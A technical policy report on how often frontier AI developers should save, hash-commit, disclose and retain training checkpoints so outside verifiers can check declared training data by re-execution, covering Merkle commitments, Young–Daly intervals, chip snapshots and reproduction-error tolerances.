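# Checkpoint Frequency, Disclosure and Retention Requirements for Verifiable Frontier Training

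## Checkpoints, training records and what a verifier checks

Training-data verification seeks to confirm, from outside a company, which data it used to train an AI model. Suppose a developer announces that it filtered documents about building biological weapons out of its training data. A verifier (a regulator, an auditor or another government) wants to know whether that is true. Undeclared data is any material the developer trained on but left out of its account, including any of the documents it said it had removed.

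A verifier can learn very little about training from the finished model alone. A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts, and no label connects a weight to the training documents that influenced it. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, starts from the observation that in general nobody can reliably work out what happened during training from the state of the trained network.

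Questioning a model reveals little about its training data, because a model that declines to discuss pathogens may never have seen the relevant documents or may have been trained later to decline. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a developer can hide a model's capabilities from outside testers, and that a developer's own list of training data may be false. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose a certificate scheme in which the checks available to a verifier depend on access. A verifier who can only query the model can check nothing about its training data, and one who also has the weights can check that test questions stayed out of training. Checking the training set itself requires access to the training data and procedure.

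So the evidence has to come from the training process, and the developer has to collect it while training runs.

### What a training record contains

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and measure training data in tokens. The training program takes a batch of tokens, measures how badly the model predicts them, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each update is called an optimizer step. In the simplest version, the new weights equal the old weights minus the gradient (the direction and rate of the error's steepest increase) times a small constant, the learning rate. Large models usually need an optimizer that also uses information from earlier steps. The most common, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages are the optimizer state, and nobody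 can continue a run exactly without them, even with the right weights and data.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training. It also includes the optimizer state when someone will need to resume or re-run training from it. Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints. A segment is the part of training between two consecutive committed checkpoints, and the interval is its length in steps, tokens or hours. The training record, which the technical papers call a training transcript, consists of the checkpoints, the ordered data, the code, the settings and the random seeds.

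A verifier also needs some assurance that the developer did not rewrite the record afterwards, which hash functions can provide. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The developer can therefore hand over the hash today and the file next year, and the verifier can check that the file has not changed. A hash that the developer hands over or publishes at a known time is a commitment, which fixes the content of the file without revealing it.

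A long training run produces many files, and a Merkle tree (or hash tree) lets the developer commit to all of them with a single hash. The developer hashes every file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one root hash remains. To show that one checkpoint out of 1,000 is included in the tree, the developer supplies that checkpoint and about ten neighbouring hashes along its path to the root, without disclosing the other 999 files.

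### The basic check

With these pieces the procedure is short.

1. While training runs, the developer saves checkpoints at the agreed interval and commits to them, one by one or through a Merkle root.
2. The developer declares the data: which documents went into which segment, in what order, with which code, settings and seeds. It commits to this declaration as well.
3. Once the commitments are in place, the verifier picks some segments.
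4. The developer opens those segments. The verifier confirms that the starting checkpoint, the end weights and the data match the hashes it already holds.
5. The verifier loads the starting checkpoint, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the committed end of the segment. This is re-execution.

The check depends heavily on the order of steps 1 to 3. Berghoff already insisted that nobody on the developer's side may know beforehand which segments the verifier will check. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for checking training that a customer has outsourced, formally assumes that the provider commits to everything before the random draw.

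The comparison in step 5 needs some slack, because the same calculation on different chips gives slightly different rounding. Choi and colleagues express the mismatch as a fraction of the distance that the weights travelled:

error = ‖re-run end − committed end‖ ÷ average distance from the start to each of the two ends

If the weights moved by 100 units during the segment and the re-run finishes one unit away from the committed end checkpoint, the error is about 1 per cent. The verifier accepts any error below a preset tolerance. If the developer trained on undeclared data in that segment, a re-run on the declared data ends at different weights from those in the committed checkpoint. The checkpoint interval determines how large this difference must be to stand out from rounding noise, as later sections explain.

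Each segment must also start where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the submitted model. Otherwise, a developer could present valid segments from a different model. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the protocol in *SciCheck*, a framework for verifying training in scientific work, does not yet enforce this. The verifier can easily check it by comparing the hash at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next, and the final hash with that of the submitted model, without opening any of the large files.

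Berghoff cautioned that a pass shows which data the developer used but not whether those data are any good. Verifying the biological-weapons claim therefore takes two steps. Re-execution tests whether the declared data are the data the developer used, and somebody must then search the declared data for the forbidden documents. The advantage is that the search covers documents, which people and software can inspect, instead of weights.

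Verifiers sample segments because a government that repeated every run in full would, as Choi and colleagues note, have to spend as much on computing as all the developers together. The audited fraction is the share of segments that the verifier re-executes. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic alternative that show someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. Liu and Sharma judge these too slow in practice, citing just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters (weights). The largest models are many thousands of times bigger.

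### From ownership disputes to hidden data

Berghoff's 2020 proposal addressed a different threat, an attacker who slips manipulated examples into a training set. It already included signed hash trees, intermediate checkpoints and a choice between repeating the whole run and repeating a sample. Berghoff also assumed that training is deterministic, so a correct re-run reproduces the weights exactly.

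*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) dropped that assumption and introduced a tolerance. The scheme is meant to settle disputes in which two parties claim to own the same model, and to let a customer who pays someone else to do the training check that the work took place. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps, records which data points it used and publishes a signed, encrypted record with a timestamp. Within each epoch (one full pass through the data), the verifier re-executes the segments in which the weights moved furthest rather than a random sample, on the reasoning that honest updates tend to be small and errors in a forged record show up best in large ones. The scheme aims to make faking a record take at least as much work as training the model. Choi and colleagues report that later researchers found weaknesses in the original scheme.

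In ownership disputes, it makes sense to aim to make forging a training record cost more than honest training. A thief has the final weights but no record of how they were produced, and would have little reason to forge one at that cost.

A developer hiding data is in a much stronger position, as Shavit (2023) explained in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a system for governments to verify each other's large training runs. The developer carried out the real run, so it knows the true record and can use it to construct a false one. It may also be willing to use more compute than the original run, perhaps double, to keep a violation secret, so a guarantee that forgery takes as much compute as training would not deter it. Shavit called this stricter problem proof-of-training-transcript and left it unsolved, warning that methods that are both efficient and hard to fool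 might be a long way off.

Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, studied a closely related problem they call proof-of-training-data. They require faithfulness, meaning that the verifier can detect checkpoints that did not come from the declared data, and uniqueness, meaning that the developer cannot find a second dataset that would lead to the same final weights through honest training. To support uniqueness, they compute the run's random seed from hashes of the dataset. Changing a single bit of one document then changes the seed, which changes the initial model and the order of all the data, so a substitute dataset no longer fits the checkpoints.

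Their main experiments used a language model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. They describe the result as a set of heuristics without a proof, and they accept that a practical check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one by only a few data points. This limit matters for claims that dangerous documents were filtered out, since there may be few of them.

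The idea nonetheless appears regularly in the policy literature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, include partially re-running declared workloads among the ways states could check on each other. They think the trusted computing facilities this needs would be hard to provide, and that most of the mechanisms they survey need years of research first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists Shavit's design among the options for verifying a treaty. The experiments, however, have used models far smaller than frontier models. Nguyen and colleagues tested models of up to 500,000 parameters, and Liu and Sharma tested models of up to about 2 billion.

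### An illustrative run

Frontier developers rarely publish enough detail to work through a real case, so the worked examples use an invented run. Its numbers describe no actual model:

- 1 trillion stored parameters. A model may use only some of them for any one token, but a checkpoint has to hold them all.
- 20 trillion tokens of training data, in 400,000 optimizer steps of 50 million tokens each.
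- 100 days of training, or about 21.6 seconds a step.

Three candidate schedules divide this run. The initial weights count as given, so each schedule has as many segments as checkpoints.

| Checkpoints | Steps per segment | Tokens per segment | Time per segment | Segments in a 1% audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | 200 billion | 24 hours | 1 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 20 billion | 2.4 hours | 10 |
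| 10,000 | 40 | 2 billion | 14.4 minutes | 100 |

The last column shows why the checkpoint interval matters even when the verifier re-executes the same amount of training. Re-executing 1 per cent of the run takes about 24 hours on a cluster as fast as the original, whatever the schedule. With 100 checkpoints, the verifier can draw only one segment to check in that time, but with 10,000 it can draw 100 separate segments.

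A checkpoint interval quoted in steps means little without the batch size. Choi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which looks infrequent compared with a 40-step segment. But each step held only about half a million tokens, so each segment covered roughly 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the shortest segment in the table.

### Saving, committing, disclosing and deleting

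A rule that requires "daily checkpoints" could refer to any of four decisions: when the developer saves a checkpoint, when it sends the hash to the verifier, whether and when the verifier sees the file, and how long the developer keeps it. In the illustrative run, the developer saves the checkpoint at step 160,000 to disk at the end of day 40. It might send the hash that evening or only when the run is over. The verifier might see the file six months later, if it draws the segment that starts there, or never. The developer will eventually want to delete the file to free disk space.

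Developers already save checkpoints for their own reasons. Saving alone does not help a verifier, because a checkpoint without a commitment shows only that the developer has the file today.

A developer can commit to weights far more often than it saves them, because a hash takes up almost no space. Liu and Sharma's system commits to a compact fingerprint of the weights at every optimizer step and replays only occasional steps. For a model of about 2 billion parameters, this takes up to 1.19 times the normal running time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for auditing fine-tuning that can save full checkpoints at sparse intervals and recompute a missing one from the nearest earlier file when an auditor needs it. But a recomputed checkpoint can be checked against a hash only if it matches the original down to the last bit. Comparing within a tolerance requires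 the committed weights themselves, so somebody must have kept them.

Disclosure can come much later and cover much less. In the protocol of Jia and colleagues, a developer with private data at first publishes only signatures of the data, then reveals data points when the verifier asks for them. Su and colleagues record Merkle commitments on a blockchain while the large files stay with the training provider, who must produce any that the draw selects. Shavit lets the developer limit disclosure further by opening its files only on a neutral cluster, an isolated set of machines that both sides trust, so the verifier learns the outcome of the check without seeing the files.

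The decision about when to delete checkpoints sets the retention period, and it can undermine the other three decisions. Shavit assumes that the developer stores the training record until the verifier has inspected it. Nguyen and colleagues try to shorten this period by having the trainer commit to one epoch of checkpoints at a time, learn which segments the verifier has drawn from that epoch, keep those and delete the rest. For one of their small models, this cut peak storage from 2,312 to 140 megabytes. But their estimate of the chance of catching a fabricated run holds only if the trainer commits to the whole run before seeing any draws, so it does not cover deletion after each epoch. They suggest, but have not tested, having the verifier select each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the draws in one epoch do not help the trainer predict those in the next.

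## When checkpoints are saved and when they are committed

Developers save checkpoints mainly because hardware breaks. Thousands of GPUs split the work of training a large model and combine their results at every optimizer step, so if one fails, the rest have to stop. The developer then replaces the faulty machine, reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats any training done since it was saved.

In a large run this happens several times a day. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training speed, cites Meta's Llama 3 405B run, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, notes that the average time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, most of them at Meta, gives an average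 of 18 minutes for a cluster of that size. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on running a much smaller cluster, quotes an estimate of about 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs.

### The Young–Daly rule

Frequent saves reduce the work a failure destroys, but each save also costs time. Young published the standard compromise in 1974 and Daly refined it in 2006. Call the time lost to one save δ, the interval between saves T and the average time between failures M. Then

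share of time lost = δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the cost of repeating work, since a failure strikes on average halfway through an interval and so destroys T/2 of training. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

best interval = √(2 × δ × M)

With a 60-second save and a failure every 3 hours (10,800 seconds), the best interval between saves is √(2 × 60 × 10,800), or about 1,138 seconds (19 minutes). The run then loses about 5.3 per cent of its time to saving and another 5.3 per cent to repeated work. Saving half as often, every 38 minutes, raises the total loss from 10.5 to 13.2 per cent, so a developer can depart considerably from the best interval without losing much more time.

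The δ in the formula counts only the time that training loses to a save, which may be far less than the time it takes to write the file. Many systems copy the weights into ordinary memory and write them to disk in the background while the next step runs. *Leto* (October 2026), which describes a system for recovering from failures on the surviving hardware, therefore measures the time lost to a save as the extra time taken by a step that includes one. If background writing cut the loss from 60 seconds to 5, the best interval in the example would fall to about five and a half minutes. The formula is half a century old, but *Leto* still uses it to set the checkpoint intervals of the systems compared in its experiments.

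### How often developers save

Few developers say how often they save checkpoints. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the same rule in different notation and gives a save interval of 48 minutes. That interval would be best for a run that fails once a day and loses 48 seconds per save, for example.

Lablup has the most detailed measurements, from the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 60 machines with eight GPUs each. Its monitoring detected 523 saves in 55 days in late 2025. During the main phase the developers saved every 133.5 minutes, about three times the 44.9 minutes that the rule gives for an 18-second save and a failure every 56 hours. They lost little training time by saving less often, about 2.2 per cent compared with 1.3 per cent at the rule's interval.

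Two more figures are second-hand. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, gives 30 minutes as the typical interval between saves, citing reports from Meta and reports on a system called MegaScale. *PHOENIX* (2026), which describes another recovery system, gives an interval of 100 steps between saves to permanent storage, at about 20 seconds per step, citing Meta's work at around 100,000 GPUs.

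| Source of the figure | Interval between saves | Saves in 100 days at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| *FFTrainer*, citing industry reports | 30 minutes | 4,800 |
| *PHOENIX*, citing Meta | about 33 minutes | 4,320 |
| *Every Activation Boosted*, for Ling-1T | 48 minutes | 3,000 |
| Lablup, for Solar Open's main phase | 133.5 minutes | about 1,080 |

All four exceed the 1,000 checkpoints of the middle schedule for the illustrative run. A developer saving at Ling-1T's pace could meet that schedule by keeping every third checkpoint. The 10,000-checkpoint schedule would require two to nine times as many saves as these developers make.

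The checkpoint files are also suitable for verification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, advises developers to save the weights, both of Adam's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the random number generator states and the step counter. A verifier needs all of these, along with the data and the code, to re-execute a segment.

A verification rule should still state its own interval, because the commercial reason for saving to disk may weaken. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 60-second save, the Young–Daly interval is six minutes and the run loses a third of its time, not counting restarts. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes, which would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training. *SPARe* explains that the Young–Daly rule then no longer gives the fastest run, because restarts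 take more time than repeated work.

Engineers have responded by making recovery depend less on saved files. In the design of Salpekar and colleagues, groups of GPUs hold copies of the same model. When one group fails, the others carry on, and the repaired group copies the current weights from them. This raised the share of time spent training from 44 to 80 per cent. *Leto* recovers from some failures without loading a checkpoint, and its checkpoint interval depends only on the failures that do require one. If three quarters of failures no longer need a checkpoint, the average time between those that do is four times as long, and the best interval doubles. A rule that only required developers to commit whatever they save could therefore yield fewer checkpoints each year.

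### What happens to the files afterwards

A checkpoint saved for recovery is no longer needed once a newer one exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving every 5 to 10 minutes, keeping the last three checkpoints and deleting older ones automatically. A developer who followed this advice would delete each routine checkpoint within about half an hour. Since the developer would already be saving checkpoints, a verification regime would mainly add the requirement to hash and keep them.

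The Solar Open developers kept many of their checkpoints instead of routinely deleting them. Storage use on their cluster grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, and Lablup attributes most of the growth to accumulating checkpoints. Each save wrote about 1.3 terabytes, so if checkpoints accounted for all of the growth, about 390 of the 523 saves were kept. Routine deletion is therefore commonly advised but not proven to be universal, and some developers might only have to add the hashes. Keeping every checkpoint is easier at this size than in the illustrative run, whose model has about ten times as many parameters.

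Some developers publish intermediate checkpoints for researchers. EleutherAI, a research group, did so for its Pythia models and also released the exact order of the training data. This let Choi and colleagues test Pythia models of 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters using only public files. They could check whether each checkpoint fitted the text used in training just before it was saved better than other text, as it should if the declared order is true. Published checkpoints help anyone developing verification methods, but they are weaker evidence about a particular run unless the developer also committed to the files during training.

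### What a commitment fixes

A commitment establishes only the latest date on which a file could have been created. The file could have been a year old when the developer hashed it. The hash also doesn't show how the file was produced, since a developer can hash random numbers or another model's weights as easily as a real checkpoint.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, are explicit about this limit. They want to pay data suppliers according to how much their data improve a model, and they designed a ledger to document the training. It opens with a Merkle root for the dataset and a hash of the initial weights. After each step or designated checkpoint the developer adds an entry with the step number, the documents used, some test results and a hash of the new weights. The entries form a chain:

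new link = SHA-256(previous link, new entry)

Each link depends on all the earlier ones, so the latest link fixes the whole history up to that point, and deleting or rewriting an early entry changes every later link. The check shows that the ledger is intact, but Xu and colleagues state that it cannot show whether the training was done correctly. Verifying the training still requires re-execution. They have tested the wider pricing system only on a very small classifier with 12 training examples per subject area, though hashing works the same way at any size.

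The ledger's dataset root would need changing for use in regulation. It commits the developer to a list of document identifiers but not to the text behind them, so a verifier interested in dangerous documents should insist on hashes of the text itself.

### Committing at each save, in batches or at the end

Suppose the developer of the illustrative run keeps 1,000 checkpoints. It could send the verifier a hash after every save, combine each day's ten hashes into a Merkle tree and send the root every evening, or wait until day 100 and send one root for the whole run.

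| Commitment | Messages in 100 days | Longest wait for a commitment | Extra hashes needed to prove one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each save | 1,000 | time needed to hash the file | none |
| Daily root | 100 | about 24 hours | about 4 |
| One root at the end | 1 | 100 days | about 10 |

Data volume is no reason to choose one schedule over another. A thousand hashes take up 32 kilobytes, and even the 10,000-checkpoint schedule produces only 320 kilobytes. Computing the hashes takes more effort because the checkpoint files are large, but the machines can share the work. In the Solar Open run, each machine wrote about 20 gigabytes per save on average. Each could hash its own part, and a Merkle tree could combine the hashes.

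The important difference is how long the developer can revise the record before committing to it. If it commits a single root at the end of a 100-day run, it can change its account of day 3 until day 100, when it knows how the whole run turned out. This gives little assurance to a verifier who worries that records were composed afterwards. Committing a root daily shortens the revision period to a day, and committing each hash immediately shortens it to the time needed to compute the hash.

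Early commitments also let the verifier notice a missing hash within hours, while the developer still has the file or can explain its absence. Arrival times provide a rough check on the run. A 400-step segment should take about 2.4 hours, so the verifier can ask about one that took five. The cause will often be an ordinary hardware failure, so a delay alone is weak evidence of misconduct.

A developer may object to immediate hashes for commercial reasons, because their timing reveals how fast the cluster runs and how often it breaks down. Daily roots hide most of this. For a run lasting months, a daily root that also includes the previous day's root looks like a sensible minimum. It is nearly as secure as immediate hashes and far more secure than a single commitment at the end. Immediate hashes are worth the extra disclosure if the verifier wants to start re-executing segments within hours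 after they finish.

In Shavit's design, too, the developer reports in batches, periodically handing over hashes of its settings, its model checkpoints and its sequence of training data. It might also have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, which would help the verifier decide where to look.

### Committing to the data before training

A developer that hashes its checkpoints promptly can still misreport its training data. If it declares the data only after training a segment, it already knows the weights at both ends and can look for a set of harmless documents that seems to explain them. Committing to the data before training the segment removes that opportunity.

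Choi and colleagues do this with the dataset-derived seed mentioned earlier. The developer hashes every document, d₁ to dₐ, joins these hashes, adds a 32-bit number r of its own choosing and hashes the result:

seed = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here H is the hash function and ∘ means joining end to end. Two public generators then turn the seed into the model's initial weights and the order of the documents. The verifier can repeat the calculation from the document hashes, without reading any text, and confirm that the run started from the right weights and followed the right order.

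A false record composed after training must lead from an acceptable starting point, through false data, to weights that already exist. The developer would want to adjust the starting point, the documents or their order until the path led to those weights, but changing any document resets both the starting point and the order. It also has to choose the documents before it knows what weights the model will have when it reaches them, so it cannot tailor a document to push those weights in a chosen direction. It could still use trial and error, but each trial would mean working through a different training run. Choi and colleagues argue that such a forgery is infeasible in practice. Their argument treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is, and they do not offer it as a complete proof.

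The number r lets a developer run several experiments on the same data. It allows about 4.3 billion different seeds, which can produce only a negligible share of the possible orders of a large dataset.

The scheme requires little of the training software beyond a fixed order and stored seeds. In the illustrative run, if the average document had 1,000 tokens, there would be 20 billion documents and 640 gigabytes of hashes. The developer would keep the list of hashes and send the verifier a single 32-byte Merkle root. Choi and colleagues suggest building the seed from a Merkle tree so that the developer could reveal selected documents without revealing the rest.

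Frontier developers rarely want to shuffle all their data at random, and many adjust the mixture during training. The method can accommodate a planned progression as long as the order within it is still random. It also works when data arrive in large blocks, if the developer commits to each block before training on it and derives a new seed each time. The illustrative run could use ten blocks of 2 trillion tokens. The method does not work for data that the model generates during training, as in reinforcement learning.

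The seed also covers only the documents the developer declared. If undeclared data entered the run too, the seed would still be correct, and the verifier would have to find the discrepancy by re-execution.

### Snapshots at random moments

Everything described so far relies on the developer to report that a run is taking place. A government checking another government may not want to assume the developer will do so. Shavit proposed that each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, record what the chip was training.

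A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a part of the weights called a shard. At random moments the firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy its shard to the developer's storage and compute a hash of it. The firmware would either keep the hash in memory that only it can write to, or sign the hash and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it sent the hash to a server, the chip could not resume until the server confirmed receipt. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounted for every hash they found.

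Snapshot times have to be random because a developer who knew when one was coming could prepare for it, and the hash would then be of something other than the real training. Checkpoints need this protection less, because re-running the training from one checkpoint must lead to the next.

The snapshots would also strengthen the data commitment. Shavit suggests that the firmware log a hash of the planned data and settings at the start of a run. At that point, the developer cannot know when a later snapshot will come or what the weights will be when it does.

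How many chips must inspectors examine? Shavit gives this formula:

s ≥ [ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))) ] × Tₘ/T

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period, and Tₘ is the length of that period in days.
- p is the desired chance of finding at least one snapshot from the run.
- H is the amount of computing that makes a run large enough to matter, counted in arithmetic operations.
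- a is the number of operations one chip performs in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.

The fraction H/aTC is the share of the developer's chips that the run must occupy. The expression 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot during the period. Their product is the chance that a single inspection succeeds, and the logarithms convert it into the number of inspections needed.

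One row of Shavit's table, calculated in 2023, covers a projected model with 280 billion parameters. Training it takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 115,000 days on one NVIDIA H100, a leading chip at the time. In this example, the developer owns 100,000 H100s, the run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. The run then occupies 3.8 per cent of the chips, and each of those has a 95 per cent chance of holding a snapshot from it. Inspecting one chip therefore has a 3.6 per cent chance of detecting the run. For a 90 per cent chance, inspectors need to examine about 62 chips a month, or 758 a year. The table gives 771, and the stated inputs do not explain the small difference. Either way, inspectors would examine less than 1 per cent of the developer's chips each year.

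The guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold H. A snapshot from the first half of such a run would not prove that the run exceeded H, because the developer could have stopped training before that point.

Taking snapshots more often than the example rate of 0.1 would barely reduce the number of chips the inspectors need. At one snapshot a day, they would still need about 720 chips a year. At one every hundred days, they would need about 2,800, because most chips would have no snapshot to inspect.

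Even this rate could slow a very large run. On 100,000 chips it produces 10,000 snapshots a day, or one about every nine seconds, and Shavit warns that the other chips may have to wait whenever one freezes. If each snapshot delayed the whole run by one second and none overlapped, the run would lose nearly 12 per cent of its time. But a larger run occupies a larger share of the chips, so inspectors could still find it with a lower snapshot rate.

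Snapshots would supplement committed checkpoints. To check a snapshot, the verifier re-executes the training from the last committed checkpoint before it and compares the relevant part of the resulting weights with the snapshot. With 1,000 checkpoints in the illustrative run, this would take 200 steps on average, or 1.2 hours on a cluster as fast as the original. With 100 checkpoints, it would take 12 hours on average.

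### What the hardware of 2026 supports

No chip on sale is known to take such snapshots. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of the field, classifies proof-of-training methods, including Shavit's, as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

Some of the components exist. According to the survey, the H100 has secret keys built in at manufacture, checks that its firmware is validly signed before starting, and can produce signed reports about its own state. Cloud companies use these features to protect customers from one another, but according to the survey they are inadequate against a government that physically has the chip. The survey also cites an earlier paper's finding that the chip's protected mode does not cover work spread across several GPUs, which would rule out using it for frontier training. This limit may no longer hold for newer chips,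 because the earlier paper added that NVIDIA had suggested including multi-GPU support in its next generation.

An alternative is to put a separate secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that reacts to tampering. Scher and Thiergart describe one that could save snapshots of the chip's memory. In November 2024 they thought a version could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. The April 2026 survey still lists the approach as needing research, and cites a warning from the approach's designers that strong physical security could take several years.

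Some difficulties would remain even with better security. The firmware has to know where in memory the weights are, which varies between training programs. It also has to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable way to do this and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt for now.

A regime that started in 2026 would therefore have to rely on hashes that the developer's own software computes. The developer would commit to the data first, then to each checkpoint soon after saving it. Inspectors could also visit the data centre, which the survey rates as already feasible. They could count the machines and ask what each one was doing, but the chips would not yet hold independent records to check the answers against.

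## How accurately a stretch of training can be re-run

Re-running a segment of training usually produces slightly different weights from those the developer committed to, even if the developer reported the segment honestly, because of rounding. The larger this difference is, the less re-execution can detect, because the verifier cannot distinguish rounding noise from a change to the data with an equally small effect.

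### Why two honest runs differ

A computer stores a limited number of digits for each value and rounds off the rest. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows that 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 differ in the last bit in the common 32-bit format.

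Training consists largely of long sums, which a GPU splits among many small processors. A program called a kernel carries out each operation on the GPU. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that different kernels add in different orders, and that training software often chooses a kernel by timing the alternatives. Some kernels let each processor add its share as soon as it finishes, so the order can change between runs on the same machine.

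The order also depends on the parallel layout, which is how the developer divides the model and data among GPUs. Four GPUs sharing a layer split its sums at different points than two GPUs would. Hardware adds further differences, which *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) lists in detail. Some chips round once after multiplying and adding, while others round after each operation. Some replace extremely small numbers with zero. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on different makes of chip.

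Rhyner and colleagues measured the combined effect on Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained it for 200 steps once on AMD chips and once on NVIDIA chips, using the 4-bit number format MXFP4 for most of the multiplication. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same data in the same order. The training loss (the model's prediction error) differed from the first step onward, typically by 0.75 per cent on web text and 1.19 per cent on computer code. The largest gaps were 13 per cent on web text and 20 per cent on code.

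Another test used only AMD chips but changed the GPU layout every 40 steps. The losses matched those of an uninterrupted single-GPU run until the first change, then differed by up to 4.2 per cent. A control that saved and reloaded checkpoints without changing the layout matched exactly, so reloading did not cause the difference. A training record therefore needs to include the layout, chip type and software versions for every segment, especially if the developer rearranges its GPUs after a failure.

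### How the differences grow

Once two runs have slightly different weights, they calculate slightly different gradients at the next step, which can push the weights further apart. Srivastava and colleagues found that the distance between models trained on different GPU types kept increasing during training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports the same pattern for models of up to 14 billion parameters, with larger errors when more steps or more layers were re-run at once.

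The weights also move further in a longer segment, so the relative error rises only if the differences grow faster than this movement. In a simple model, each step adds a new difference of fixed size, existing differences grow by 0.1 per cent a step, and the weights move steadily in one direction. The growth rate is invented to show the effect of compounding. The difference, as a share of the segment's movement, is 1.02 times its one-step value after 40 steps, 1.23 times after 400 and 13.4 times after 4,000. A tolerance set for the shortest segments in the illustrative run would then reject honest daily segments.

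If random rounding errors did not compound, they would partly cancel, and the relative error could fall as the segment got longer. The verifier therefore has to measure how the error grows on the model it is checking.

### Measuring the reproduction error

Reproduction error, the measure from the first section, is the distance between the re-run and committed end weights, divided by how far the weights moved during the segment. Choi and colleagues divide by the average of the movement in the re-run and in the committed segment. Nguyen and colleagues divide by the re-run's movement alone, as does the example below. The choice makes almost no difference when the two sets of end weights are close. Dividing by movement accounts for changes in the learning rate during training, which make the weights move much further in some segments than in others.

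For example, a model with only two weights might start a segment at (2, 5). The verifier trains on the declared data and reaches (2.3, 5.4), which is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 from the start. The table compares two possible committed ends, one from an honest developer and one from a developer who also trained on undeclared data.

| Segment | Committed end | Distance from re-run end | Reproduction error |
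|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2.303, 5.404) | 0.005 | 1% |
| Altered | (2.36, 5.48) | 0.1 | 20% |

With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the verifier accepts the honest segment and rejects the altered one. At 0.5 per cent it would reject both, falsely flagging the honest segment, and at 25 per cent it would accept both and miss the undeclared data. The calculation is the same for a trillion weights, with one squared difference per weight under the square root.

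### Setting the tolerance

Choi and colleagues call a segment reproducible if re-running it gives an error below a tolerance ε with probability greater than 1 − δ, where the randomness comes from the hardware. An honest developer's risk of a false alarm on that segment is therefore below δ. Raising ε reduces false alarms but lets larger alterations pass.

Theory does not supply a value for ε, so the verifier has to measure honest noise. In their GPT-2 experiments, with segments of 1,000 steps, Choi and colleagues retrained on the declared data several times and used the distances between these runs as a guide. Nguyen and colleagues use a fixed rule. Their verifier trains a model of its own, re-executes segments of that run, and multiplies the largest error by ten:

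tolerance = max(10 × largest error in the verifier's own segments, 0.0001)

They tested this on three kinds of small network, each with at most about 500,000 parameters. The verifier drew ten 50-step segments from each submitted run and rejected the run if any segment exceeded the tolerance. It rejected no honest runs for two of the three networks.

The third was a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, and its GPU operations did not repeat exactly. The tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's own run, which implies that the largest honest error ranged from 0.5 to 8.4 per cent. At a tolerance of 0.84, a committed end could be wrong by 84 per cent of the segment's movement and still pass. One segment passed with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65, although only 35 of its 50 steps had been run.

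Wide tolerances did not prevent false alarms. The verifier rejected 3 per cent of the honest convolutional runs (about 4 of 135) after re-execution, and a separate statistical test raised the total to 4.4 per cent. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with newly trained verifier models, re-execution caused no false alarms, so one calibration run seems too few.

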